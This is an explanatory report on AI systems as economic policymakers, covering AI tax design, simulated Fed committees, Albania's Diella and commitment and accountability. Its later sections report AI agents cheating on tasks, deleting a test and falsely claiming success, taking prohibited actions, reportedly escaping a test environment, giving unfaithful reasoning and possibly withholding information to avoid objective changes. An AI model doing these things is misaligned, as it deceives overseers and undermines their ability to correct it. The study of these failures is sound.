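Karten and colleagues say in one place that the planner's results were better than those of a Saez schedule and in another that they were similar, so the safest conclusion is that the planner roughly matched the formula. Their welfare measure divides each worker's wellbeing by the worker's pre-tax income, so that the poor count for more. But a worker who halves their hours then counts twice as much, so a planner could improve its score partly by discouraging work.

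In one version, the workers voted each year whether to keep the planner or replace it with a challenger, and welfare rose further. This result is weak evidence about real voters, because the biographies largely determined what the workers wanted.

Work in 2026 has moved beyond income tax. *Grounding Large Language Models in DSGE Simulators for Policy Generation and Forecasting* (2026) connects language models to DSGE models, a type of macroeconomic model that many central banks use. *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (2026) addresses local economic management.

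### A redistribution rule that players voted for

Raphael Koster and colleagues at DeepMind let people judge a rule for sharing money instead of scoring it with a formula. In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), groups of four played an investment game for real money. In each of ten rounds, one player received 10 coins and the other three each received the same number, between 2 and 10. Players chose how many coins to put into a common fund. The fund grew by 60 percent, and a rule determined each player's share.

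Suppose one player has 10 coins, three others have 2 each, and everyone contributes half. The fund grows from 8 coins to 12.8. An equal split gives each player 3.2 coins, so the rich player loses 1.8 by contributing and has a reason to stop. Paying players in proportion to the coins they put in gives the rich player 8 and the others 1.6 each, which preserves the original inequality. A third rule pays players according to the fraction of their own coins that they contribute. Everyone again gets 3.2 coins if all contribute half, but a rich player who contributed nothing would get nothing, compared with 1.2 coins under an equal split.

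The researchers first trained simulated players to imitate how people had contributed and voted in earlier games, then trained an AI system to find a rule that would win those players' votes. The system's rule was close to the third one, but it paid very little to players who contributed less than about half of their coins.

New groups of people then played under both the AI's rule and a rival rule, and voted on which to use in a further game. The AI's rule won roughly 60 percent of the votes against the standard rules, and it also beat rules that human players had designed.

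A system that learns to win votes has the same incentives as Alesina and Tabellini's politician, who needs to satisfy only a majority. In this game, the three poorer players could always outvote the rich one. They had some reason to keep the rich player satisfied, because the fund would have been much smaller without the rich player's coins, but a minority with less to contribute would not have had that protection.

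### Interest rates chosen by trial and error

In 2021 Natascha Hinterlang and Alina Tänzer used reinforcement learning to find interest rate rules for the United States. They used data from 1987 to 2007 to estimate how inflation and output had responded to interest rates, then trained a system to keep both close to target in a simulation based on those estimates. In that simulation, the learned rules outperformed common rules and the Fed's actual decisions.

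The comparison with the Fed is weaker evidence than it seems. Hinterlang and Tänzer assumed that people would respond to interest rates in the same way under a new rule, an assumption Kydland and Prescott had criticised in control theory. The system was also trained on a model of the economy estimated with data from the whole period, while the Fed had only the data available at the time.

More sophisticated learning methods do not always find better rules. *Reinforcement Learning for Monetary Policy Under Macroeconomic Uncertainty* (Wang, Feinstein and Chen, 2025) compared nine methods in a simulated economy whose behaviour was changing and uncertain. A simple method that keeps a table of the estimated value of each interest rate change in each economic condition performed best, ahead of neural networks and the Taylor rule. However, its results varied a great deal, with an average score of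 −615 and a spread of about 310.

### Simulated Fed meetings

Language models can also imitate the people who set interest rates. *MiniFed* (Seok, Wen and colleagues, 2024) described an early simulation in which each model played a member of the Fed's committee. *FedSight AI* (Hou, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reported 93.75 percent accuracy in predicting decisions from 2023 and 2024. The Fed held 16 regular meetings in those years, so this amounts to one wrong prediction.

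*FOMC In Silico* (Kazinnik and Sinclair, 2026), the largest test so far, simulated 218 meetings from 2000 to June 2026. Each simulated member received a biography, recent speeches and the economic data available at the time. The members discussed the economy, stated their preferred rates and voted on the chair's proposal.

| | Simulated committee | Taylor rule | Forecast of no change |
|---|---|---|---|
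| Correct on rise, cut or hold, all 218 meetings | 91 percent | – | 66 percent |
| Average error, all 218 meetings | 0.08 points | – | 0.13 points |
| Correct direction, 74 meetings with a rate change | 92 percent | 66 percent | 0 percent |
| Average error, 74 meetings with a rate change | 0.13 points | 0.35 points | 0.37 points |

Always forecasting no change does fairly well because the Fed usually leaves rates alone, but the simulation is much better at predicting when rates will move. A language model may be remembering past decisions, but the average error was similar for meetings before (0.082 points) and after (0.091 points) October 2023, when its training data ended. Only about twenty meetings fall after that date.

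Predicting the Fed's decisions is a different task from choosing good policy. An AI system that copied the Fed accurately would also have waited until March 2022 to raise interest rates.

Kazinnik and Sinclair mainly want to use the simulation for experiments that nobody could run on the real committee. When a president's demand reached only the chair, the other members outvoted the chair and the decision did not change. When the president made the same demand publicly, members' preferred rates moved by about a tenth of the requested amount. In a scenario with high inflation and weak growth, replacing four of the twelve members with historical opponents of inflation changed the year-end rate by 1.68 points, far more than changing the chair or the mandate did.

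The result about membership agrees with Rogoff's emphasis on appointments, but it partly follows from the model's inputs, since the biographies include which members favour higher rates. The result about pressure depends on whether a language model yields to a president as much as a Fed governor would.

Researchers can also use the simulation to compare a discussion with a mechanical vote. Holm-Hadulla (2026), in *Discussion of FOMC in Silico*, calls the difference between the two the "deliberation wedge". Kazinnik and Sinclair found that discussion did not improve the committee's forecasts, but that dissent rose by about 40 percent without discussion.

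### What central banks use AI for

Kazinnik and Sinclair presented their system at the ECB in March 2026 as a way to study how committee members influence one another. They have also discussed it at a meeting of the Bank of England's rate-setting committee. Neither central bank has given such a system a vote, and people still decide interest rates at both banks and at the Fed.

Most of the uses of AI that central banks have described are analytical. In *AI and Central Banks* (2024), the International Monetary Fund lawyers Liu, Gullo and Bechara gave as examples a climate-risk assessment tool that the ECB developed with the Spanish and German central banks, and a Fed project to estimate the probability of a recession. They argued that a central bank remains responsible for a decision even if it relied heavily on AI, and should be able to explain how far the system influenced the decision.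 They also recommended human review and a way to switch the system off.

An official who can reject an AI system's advice may still come to follow it routinely. The system would then have more influence than its formal role gives it, and outsiders would find this hard to detect unless the central bank published the advice alongside its decisions.

### Albania's virtual minister

On 11 September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a member of his cabinet. Diella had started that January as a chatbot on the government's website. Rama said it would oversee the government's purchases from private companies and make public tenders "100% incorruptible". A week later, Diella's avatar appeared on a screen in parliament and gave a speech about helping people rather than replacing them (Semini, *Albania's AI-generated minister addresses parliament*, 2025).

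The appointment gave Diella little legal authority. A decree of 19 September made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual ministry, according to Kayser-Bril's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade*. Diella was to help draft tender documents, propose eligibility criteria and price limits, and check bidders' paperwork. McCarthy Tétrault's *Albania Makes History with AI Cabinet Member* notes that a human expert would review its recommendations at every stage.

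In February 2026 Diella was still a chatbot. An IT expert told Shehu (*World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*, 2026) that there was no public evidence of it making decisions on its own. Brojka (*AI in Public Procurement in Albania*, 2026) found that the procurement law allows AI to help with drafting, auctions, complaints and contract monitoring, but does not establish which institution is liable for errors. She expected the government to buy a separate system for these tasks.

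By mid-November Rama was saying the government was ready to start building its new procurement system. Diella would oversee technical specifications, price limits and the evaluation of bids, and people would still make the decisions, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, a government report. The economy minister hopes to introduce AI into procurement by autumn 2027, the agency reports in *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*. 24 Orë announced in November, in *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*, that a second assistant, Gjoni, is due to join Diella.

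Even a system that only makes recommendations could affect who wins a contract, because the eligibility criteria it recommends can exclude a competitor before anyone compares bids. Brojka warns that a system trained on past tenders could learn to favour companies that won through bribery. Kayser-Bril fears that someone could deliberately manipulate a system by altering its training data or code, perhaps without leaving a trace.

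IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that prosecutors accuse senior officials at the agency that built Diella of rigging tenders in exchange for kickbacks, though Diella's development is not one of the tenders in question. Having an AI system judge bids instead of officials would not remove the opportunity for corruption if other officials controlled the system.

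Romania's government had made a similar announcement in 2023, when it introduced an "AI councillor" called Ion to summarise citizens' wishes. Kayser-Bril reports that the prime minister's live conversation with Ion was staged, and that Ion's website had stopped working by early 2025.

### Who chose the goal, and who could refuse

Of these cases, only Koster's experiment let the people affected vote against the AI's rule, though the researchers chose the AI's goal, which was to win votes.

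| System | What it did | Who chose its objective | Who could refuse the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Economist | Set taxes in a simulation; people later played under them | Researchers | Researchers |
| LLM Economist | Set taxes in a simulation | Researchers | Simulated workers, in the version with voting |
| Democratic AI | Divided real money in an experiment | Researchers | Players, by majority vote |
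| Learned interest rate rules | Set rates in a simulation | Researchers | Researchers |
| Simulated Fed committees | Predicted the Fed's decisions | Researchers | Anyone using the predictions |
| Central banks' AI tools | Analysed data and made forecasts | Central banks | Central bank officials |
| Diella | Answered questions online; procurement role still planned | Albania's government | A procurement expert, under the plan |

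## Giving an AI policymaker its objective and keeping it fixed

Programmers can write down an AI policymaker's objective, whereas a government can only guess what a human central banker wants. An AI with the right objective might therefore seem to need none of the arrangements that restrain central bankers.

### A machine with society's own objective

Kydland and Prescott's argument does not depend on human weakness. They were not writing about AI, so applying it to a machine is an extrapolation, but the same algebra applies. In the worked example, an AI system that minimised society's loss anew each period would produce average inflation of 2 percent and an expected loss of 7.5. Faster computers or better data would not remove this inflation bias.

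The programmers could reduce the expected loss by changing the system's objective. If they lowered the weight on output from society's 0.5 to 0.2, the loss would fall to about 6.01. They could do better by keeping the weight at 0.5 and making the system aim for normal output instead of output 4 percent above it, which would reduce the loss to 5.5, the same as under the best contingent rule.

The programmers could also reach 5.5 by changing how the system learns. Suppose that in training it has to choose a complete rule, π = a − cε, and that simulated workers learn the rule before they agree wages. The workers expect inflation of a, so a higher a never raises output, and the expected loss is

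½[a² + 9c² + 0.5(16 + 9(1 − c)²)]

This is smallest when a is zero and c is one third, and these values give the best contingent rule. The inflation bias would return if the system, once in use, recalculated its best choice each period after wages were fixed. Two systems with the same objective could therefore produce different inflation rates if only one of them recalculated.

If the system also has to keep promises about future interest rates, its designers have to do more than remove the average bias. Woodford explains that standard engineering methods are used to choose the best action based on the current state of the thing being controlled, and don't take into account past events that no longer affect it. A system built this way could not keep a promise to hold rates high after a shock, because its inputs would not include the promise. Its designers would have to add past promises to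 the inputs and reward the system for keeping them.

### Who can rewrite the objective?

Suppose a government installs the system that aims for normal output, and people trust it and agree wages on the assumption of zero inflation. The government could then reduce society's loss by 1.33 by switching the system to society's true objective for one period. McCallum made the same objection to contracts for human central bankers. *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence* treats the central bank and the government together as the body that has to commit itself. With an AI policymaker, that body includes everyone who can retrain the system, replace it, change its instructions or switch it off, as well as the company's engineers if a private company built it.

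Rogoff answered this kind of objection by arguing that legislatures are slow. An AI policymaker would lack that protection, because an official with the right access could change one number in its objective function in an afternoon. Outsiders might never learn of the change, whereas they would read about a governor's dismissal in the newspapers.

People who agree wages would take this into account. Let p be the chance that the government switches the system to society's objective after wages are fixed. On average, the original system chooses inflation of πᵉ/3, and the altered one (πᵉ + 4)/3. Expectations are right on average only if πᵉ = 2p, which makes society's expected loss 5.5 + (4p + 2p²)/3.

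| Chance that the government alters the objective | Inflation people expect (percent) | Average output gap if it does not (percent) | Society's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 5.5 |
| 10 percent | 0.2 | −0.13 | 5.64 |
| 50 percent | 1 | −0.67 | 6.33 |
| 100 percent | 2 | – | 7.5 |

If people doubt that the government will leave the system alone, output falls below normal even in years when it does, because inflation is then lower than they expected. But a partly credible commitment is still worth having, since reducing the chance of interference from 100 to 50 percent recovers 1.17 of the possible gain of 2.

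*An Investigation of the Gains from Commitment in Monetary Policy* (Schaumburg and Tambalotti, 2003) reaches a similar result in a different model, which has no average inflation bias. The central bankers in this model all have the same goal and keep their own promises, but may drop their predecessors' promises. Each period, a newcomer has a fixed chance of taking over and making a new plan. Most of the gains from commitment come at fairly low levels of credibility, measured by how long a plan lasts on average.

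Their model fits AI systems well, because developers replace them often. If a central bank adopted a new version every year and each version made a new plan, its promises would last only a year, however reliable each version was. Frequent replacement would do no harm in the model if each new version followed the plan it would have chosen long ago, before there were any expectations to exploit. Developers could train each new version to do this, but only if whoever instructs them wants the old promises kept.

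A compulsory delay would remove much of the government's temptation to change the objective. If a new objective that allowed higher inflation took effect only after people had been able to agree new wages, they would expect the higher inflation and the government would gain nothing from the change. Since employers typically reset wages once a year, the delay would have to be at least a year. It would also have to apply to retraining or replacing the system, or the government could change the objective by installing a different one.

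A delay of a year would be dangerous in an emergency, so the government would also need a quick way to overrule the system. Lohmann's costly override would provide one. With the system that aims for normal output, the government's gain from an override is 1.33 whatever the shock, as it is under Walsh's contract. If an override carried a penalty of 2 for the government, perhaps through public embarrassment, the government would leave the system alone in an ordinary recession but could still step in when something outside the model, such as a war, made the gain much larger.

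Lohmann's central banker raises inflation just enough to avoid an override, but an AI policymaker should not adjust its policy to avoid being overruled. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, warn that an advanced system that foresaw a change to its objective might withhold information to prevent it. A system trained to avoid being overruled might also learn to withhold information to prevent an override.

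Keeping an AI policymaker's objective fixed creates a conflict between credibility and safety. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, notes that algorithms are often easier to correct than people once someone has found a fault. This helps if the objective is wrong, but it also lets a government that wants to inflate change the objective more easily. The system should not be built to resist changes, because it would then protect a mistaken objective as firmly as a good one. Overriding the objective should therefore be slow and difficult for officials and developers, but the system should accept any change they make lawfully.

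### What designers write and what systems learn

An objective may be wrong even if nobody tampers with it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare the reward function used to train an AI system with an employment contract. A complete contract would specify what the employee receives for every action in every situation. Nobody can write one, because people cannot foresee every situation, courts cannot verify everything that matters, and careful drafting is expensive. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that reward functions are incomplete for similar reasons, and call the resulting errors "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". They cite a system that OpenAI rewarded for points in a boat-racing game, which learned to circle the targets that gave points and never finished the race.

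Human contracts are incomplete too, but people fill many of the gaps. Suppose a contract pays a worker for each box carried across a room, and a vase is in the way. The worker will walk around it, even though the contract doesn't mention vases, because breaking it could mean a bill, a bad reputation or guilt. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will knock it over. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the same reasoning to language models, and adds that designers would struggle to turn complex human values into a reward function even if they could list every situation.

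Central banks rely heavily on people to fill gaps in their mandates. A governor whose only legal goal was stable prices would still hesitate to let a large bank collapse. A program that minimised the loss in the worked example would respond to the collapse only if it affected inflation or output. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest giving systems information about the wider results of their work as well as a score for the immediate task. For an interest rate system, this might include bank failures and home repossessions, but someone would have to decide how much each mattered compared with inflation.

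They also point out that people sometimes leave a contract incomplete on purpose and renegotiate when they know more. Designers can do this with rewards, but each revision of an AI policymaker's objective would be an opportunity to inflate. A fixed timetable for revisions, with the same delay before they took effect, would let designers correct mistakes without surprising anyone.

An AI system can also be given a sound objective but learn to satisfy the measure of it instead, which AI researchers call reward hacking. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, which includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

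Averaged over 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. Such a wide range suggests that developers can do a lot to reduce cheating. But two of Google's newer models, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, cheated in 8.0 and 18.6 percent of runs, so a good result for one model is weak evidence about another from the same company.

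Even the better models may cheat on harder tasks. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions in cybersecurity tests and then took them anyway. The UK's AI Security Institute, which ran the tests, used another language model to look for cheating and treats its figures as minimums because that model may have missed some cases. 东方财富网's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report, reports that in July a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face while looking for test answers.

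Agents also misreport their results in everyday use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2 percent of 8,600 real programming sessions. One agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported that the conversion was complete.

These studies mostly concern programming and computer security, where an agent can often alter the files that determine its score. A system that only set an interest rate would have far fewer opportunities to manipulate its score, since a statistical office measures prices independently. The danger would grow with the system's powers. If it could also change sales taxes or energy subsidies, it could lower measured inflation for a year without reducing the pressure on other prices. If its score depended on its own inflation forecast, it could meet a 2 percent target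 by forecasting 2 percent.

Governments would therefore still have to judge an AI policymaker partly by its record, as Rogoff expected them to judge candidates for central banker. An AI's record could be much longer than a person's, because testers can put a system through thousands of simulated recessions before it sets a real interest rate. However, the record would cover only the version they tested and the situations they thought of.

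### When everyone knows the rule

A central bank usually gains from being predictable, but only if nobody can profit by changing the information it uses. Under the Taylor rule, a rise of 0.1 percentage points in measured inflation raises the interest rate by 0.15 points, which is worth £1.5 million a year to someone who has lent £1 billion at rates that follow the policy rate. No single shop can move a national price index that far, but a large trader might be able to move a market measure of expected inflation for a few hours, which would be enough to profit if an AI system relied on the measure at a known time.

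Firms have manipulated the inputs to known formulas before. In 2012 regulators fined Barclays for submitting false figures for Libor, a benchmark interest rate calculated from banks' own estimates of their borrowing costs. Some of the false figures were meant to benefit the bank's traders.

An AI policymaker would be easier to study than a committee. Kazinnik and Sinclair could only imitate the Fed's committee, but anyone with a copy of an AI policymaker could run the system itself millions of times and search for inputs that led to a decision they could profit from. Firms' own AI agents could do much of the searching.

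A successful trick for manipulating an AI policymaker might spread quickly. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents that could see one another's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 percent cheated too. After an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 percent still did. On a new problem, 70 percent of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those that had seen no earlier work. A central bank that publicly condemned a way of manipulating its system might therefore also advertise it. But Vaid's agents were teammates, whereas rival firms would have reason to keep a profitable trick secret, which would slow its spread and make it harder to discover.

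Faster pricing by firms' agents could also weaken the temptation to inflate. In the worked example, if it halved b, the response of output to surprise inflation, from 1 to 0.5, the inflation bias under discretion would fall from 2 to 1 percent. But monetary policy would also become less useful in a recession.

A central bank could keep some of its system's workings private as a defence against strategic behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that people who draft contracts sometimes deliberately omit terms for this reason. But if outsiders could not see the objective, they could not tell whether the government had changed it, and would expect more inflation. It would be better to publish the objective and the system's usual response to inflation and unemployment, but restrict access to working copies of the system. The system should also use averages over weeks or months, which are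 harder to manipulate than a price at a single moment.

### Pay, reputation and the other tools

Some tools that economists proposed for central bankers would work on an AI policymaker with little change, but others depend on human motives.

| Tool | With a human central banker | With an AI policymaker |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative preferences | The government infers them from a career | Programmers specify them, and testers check what the system learned |
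| Inflation contract | The banker loses pay, standing or a second term | Programmers add the penalty to the objective function |
| Target below the rate society wants | The banker aims for it and usually misses | Works in the same way, but aiming for normal output is simpler |
| Reputation | The banker keeps promises to be trusted later | Works only if the objective counts future trust and the system expects to remain in use |
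| Costly override | The government uses it only in emergencies | Works in the same way if the public can see each use |

The inflation contract is easier to enforce when the policymaker is a program, because the penalty is part of the calculation that produces the decision. The government would have to alter the system beforehand to avoid the penalty, whereas it has to penalize a person after the inflation has happened, when it may prefer not to. Programmers would still have to check what the system had learned before choosing the size of the penalty.

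Money and status have no obvious value to a machine. A language model might write as if it cared about its reputation, since it learned from human writing, but that would be a weak basis for trusting it with interest rates. Programmers could instead set how much weight the system gives to the future. In the worked example, a promise of zero inflation is worth keeping if the next period has at least two thirds of the weight of the present one, and programmers could set that weight at 0.99. But if the system's objective counted only its own time in use, and it had an even chance of being replaced before the next period, the effective weight would be about 0.5 and the promise would not be credible.

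Pay, reputation and the threat of dismissal would still influence the people who control the system. An engineer who could lose their career for secretly changing it has a reason to refuse a minister who asks them to, and a company that hopes to sell its system to other governments has a reason to support that engineer. Walsh's contract and Rogoff's advice about appointments would therefore apply to whoever is allowed to retrain the system.

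## Mandates, explanations and dismissal applied to AI policymakers

The people who control an AI policymaker would have to answer for its decisions. Under Bovens's definition of accountability, they would have to explain those decisions to overseers who could question the explanation and impose consequences. Information is easier to get from an AI system than from a central banker, but the system loses nothing if its decisions are bad.

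### Rerunning a decision

An operator who has kept the exact version of an AI system and a log of its inputs can rerun its past decisions with different inputs as often as necessary, which is impossible with a central bank governor. For example, the operator could change last March's unemployment figure and see whether the system would still have raised rates.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated such experiments on language models. One model, asked about a short piece of code that picked a random number, gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 attempts. When the code's two inputs were renamed from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts, so the names had caused most of the errors. A full investigation of 5 to 15 experiments cost about $1 to $2.

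An auditor could test an interest rate decision in the same way. If the system's inputs included a minister's speech against high rates, the auditor could delete the speech and run the system again. A different result would be good evidence that political pressure had influenced the decision.

However, one rerun would prove little because, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out, a language model can give different outputs for identical inputs. If a system raised rates in 55 of 100 runs with the speech and 50 of 100 without it, the difference could easily be chance. Reruns also require a working copy of the system, which a central bank may want to keep from traders. The public would then have to rely on an auditor with access to it.

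### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

A language model will always give reasons when a legislator asks for them. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) calls an explanation faithful if it identifies every causally important factor and correctly describes how they relate. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text can be persuasive without being faithful.

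Researchers can test this by planting a hint, such as a user's suggested answer, in a question. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) did this with 12 models and 498 multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, the written reasoning acknowledged the hint between 39.7 and 89.9 percent of the time, depending on the model. Young cites earlier tests by Chen and colleagues, which found rates of 25 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1. These figures depend partly on how the cases are classified, since three methods gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart for the same cases.

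Using a keyword search, Young found that models acknowledged hints in about 87.5 percent of their working notes but only 28.6 percent of their final answers. A legislature should therefore ask for the notes as well as the published explanation. Models acknowledged hints that appealed to the user's opinion 53.9 percent of the time, among the lowest rates for any type of hint, which is worrying for a system that reads ministers' speeches.

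Explanations do contain some useful information. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's explanation helped other models predict what that model would do in a similar case. For example, if predictions are right 70 percent of the time without the explanation and 79 percent with it, the explanation has provided 30 percent of the possible improvement. Across 18 models, this share ranged from 11 to 37 percent.

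But 5 to 15 percent of the explanations misled every predictor. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car kill four men rather than swerve into four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men. An AI system that designed taxes could likewise state a neutral principle and apply it to only one group.

Models are also poor at identifying what would have changed their decisions. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had seven models predict from people's age and education whether they earned more than $50,000, then asked for a change to each person's details that would reverse the prediction. About 97 percent of the changes worked, but many were far larger than necessary. When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, only 36 percent of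 the changes reversed the prediction. Newer models may do better, but a legislator who wants to know what inflation forecast would have led to a rate rise should still ask for the model to be rerun with different forecasts.

American law already requires something similar of government agencies. According to Caputo, they must give the true reasons for a decision and may not make up a plausible justification afterwards. Courts can check the reasons and the evidence even when they cannot judge the decision itself. An AI policymaker could meet this requirement by giving reasons that an auditor can test. Suppose it reports that it raised rates because wages were growing by 5 percent. The auditor can change the figure to 3 percent, and if the system still raises rates, the stated reason was incomplete or false.

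Caputo hopes that interpretability tools, which read a model's internal activity, will give more assurance than courts can get from human agencies. The evidence so far is discouraging. Karvonen and colleagues tried three such tools, and none helped another AI system predict how a model's behaviour would change. Reruns are cruder but currently more dependable.

### Who answers for a mistake

Dismissing an official removes a bad decision-maker and warns the next one. Replacing an AI system removes the fault only if the new version doesn't share it, and warns only the people responsible for the system. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) concludes that AI should not have the final say because it "carries no loss". This conclusion is too strong if someone else stands to lose enough when the system fails. For example, a railway company is accountable for its signals, even though the signals themselves lose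 nothing in a crash.

Too many people may share responsibility for an AI system's decisions. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) argues that accountability is lost because those who design, buy, operate and oversee a system can each blame the others. In traditional government, a named minister answers to parliament for everything officials do. The paper's example is Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients. The government gradually removed human review, and hundreds of thousands of the debts turned out to be unlawful. It took a Royal Commission to establish who was accountable.

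A law that created an AI policymaker could divide the responsibility in advance, for example like this:

| Who | What they answer for | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Minister | The goal, and the decision to delegate | Loss of office |
| Head of the agency that runs the system | Testing the system and stopping it in time | Dismissal |
| Supplier | Concealed faults and unauthorised changes | Damages and lost contracts |
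| Auditor | Faults that reruns should have revealed | Loss of the appointment |

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that a government may already exclude a company from a contract if the company cannot show who is accountable for its AI agents. In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) propose treating some AI systems as actors in society alongside people, states and companies, but do not propose making them legal persons. A person or company would therefore still have to pay for any damage the systems cause.

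### When overseers can no longer judge the system

It would be unfair, and probably useless, to punish an agency head for missing an error that no human could have noticed. Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that existing forms of accountability assume that overseers and those they oversee have roughly comparable minds. Central bankers know more than legislators, but legislators with staff economists can still judge whether inflation is on target, assess testimony and replace the bank's leaders. These checks work independently, so a secretive central bank, for example, may still have to answer questions.

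Rost expects the checks to fail together if a system is far more capable than its overseers, because people could not follow its published reasoning, evaluate its answers or tell when to replace it. Better tools might solve the problem if the reasoning were hidden, but not if it were beyond human understanding.

Rost mainly considers a superintelligence that outperforms every human institution at a broad range of tasks. A system that only sets interest rates need not be a superintelligence, and its overseers have several ways to judge a decision they cannot fully follow.

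They could judge the system by its results. Rost considers this the most promising reply, but warns that a very capable system could influence the figures used to judge it. An independent statistical office reduces that danger for inflation. A bigger problem is that faults could take many years to detect. Suppose luck alone typically makes annual inflation miss its target by 1.5 percentage points. If a faulty system added half a point to inflation every year, it would take about 36 years of data to distinguish the fault from bad luck with reasonable confidence. A fault that added a full point would take about nine years.

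Overseers could also compare the system with rival models, if the rivals did not make the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, against a usual range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. At face value, averaging three such models would reduce the typical error by only 8 percent, compared with 32 percent for three people whose errors had a correlation of 0.2.

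That comparison probably exaggerates the problem. Spiro measured each error as the gap between a forecast and an outcome of 0 or 1, so an unpredictable event gives every forecaster a similar error even if they reason independently. The models tested are also old. But better measures also suggest that models tend to make the same mistakes. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different companies choose the same wrong answers more often than chance would explain. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Rival models are therefore useful for finding some errors, but their agreement is weak evidence that a decision is right.

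Outside auditors can rerun a decision with different inputs without understanding all the reasoning behind it, but they have to guess which inputs might matter. AI assistants can help them, but Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, found that weaker AI overseers generally succeed less often as the gap in ability between them and the system they oversee grows.

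Rost's argument is strongest for tasks whose results are slow to appear or hard to measure. Rost similarly concludes that an AI system should have authority only in areas where people can judge it by its results.

### What a committee adds

When a member of the Fed's rate-setting committee dissents, outsiders learn that someone with the same information disagreed, and why. A single AI system can report that it favoured a rate rise in 60 of 100 runs, which shows that the decision was close, but every run reflects the same training.

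AI agents can debate and vote, as in Hou and colleagues' simulated Fed meetings, but if they all use the same underlying model, they may share its mistakes. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026), which describes an investment system with 21 portfolio-construction agents, warns that shared errors could turn the agents' apparent variety into "a single hidden bet". It recommends using models from several companies and combining them with conventional formulas. A rate-setting committee could similarly combine several models with the Taylor rule and some human members.

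Discussion among the agents could also reduce the variety of their views. In *Modeling Hawkish-Dovish Latent Beliefs in Multi-Agent Debate-Based LLMs* (2025), simulated committee members see one another's decisions and then revise their own. It would be better to record each agent's first vote before the discussion so that outsiders could see who changed position.

Staggered terms would be easy to copy. If a committee of five models replaced one each year, a faulty new version would have only one vote, and the other four could keep following earlier promises. Varied views are harder to arrange, because governments get them by appointing people with different careers, while someone would have to choose or write an AI member's views. A government that could do this alone could create a loyal majority, so each new model should need the same kind of confirmation as a new governor.

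### Protection from dismissal

For-cause protection lets a central banker raise rates without fear of losing the job. This reassurance is unnecessary for an AI system, which could repeat a serious fault at every decision until someone stopped it. The law should therefore make the system easy to stop, while making it difficult for anyone to benefit from doing so.

Protection from dismissal makes sense for the people who run and audit an AI policymaker, because they may have to stop it against a minister's wishes or refuse to stop it when a minister wants lower interest rates. Rules in dangerous industries offer a model. *Who Can Say No?* cites American rules that give workers on offshore installations authority to stop work, and others that protect nuclear workers who raise safety concerns.

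A government could still invent a fault to justify stopping the system, as a president might use an old mortgage application against a governor. To remove the incentive, the rules should not let a government that stops the system choose the interest rate. The rate could stay where it was until a protected human committee met. *Who Can Say No?* also describes a banking rule that whoever enters a payment cannot approve it. By the same principle, whoever stops the system should not choose its replacement.

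This arrangement works only if the human committee can still do the job. People who have not set interest rates for ten years would be poor substitutes in a crisis, so they would need regular practice and their own staff.

### Decisions that people may have to keep

Administrative law also limits what a legislature can delegate. Caputo explains that Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow and must be explicit when it delegates a very important question. Agencies must usually publish a proposed rule and consider the public's comments. Caputo writes about using AI to regulate AI. In one of his examples, a system proposes when companies must test their models for dangerous abilities. The system would do the research under clear instructions, and an accountable person might still have to accept or reject the result.

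These procedures would also suit economic rules, but they have limits. A court can check that a system considered every comment, yet the system may still have given too little weight to the people who wrote them. Caputo calls the analysis preliminary and suggests that some areas may be best left entirely to humans.

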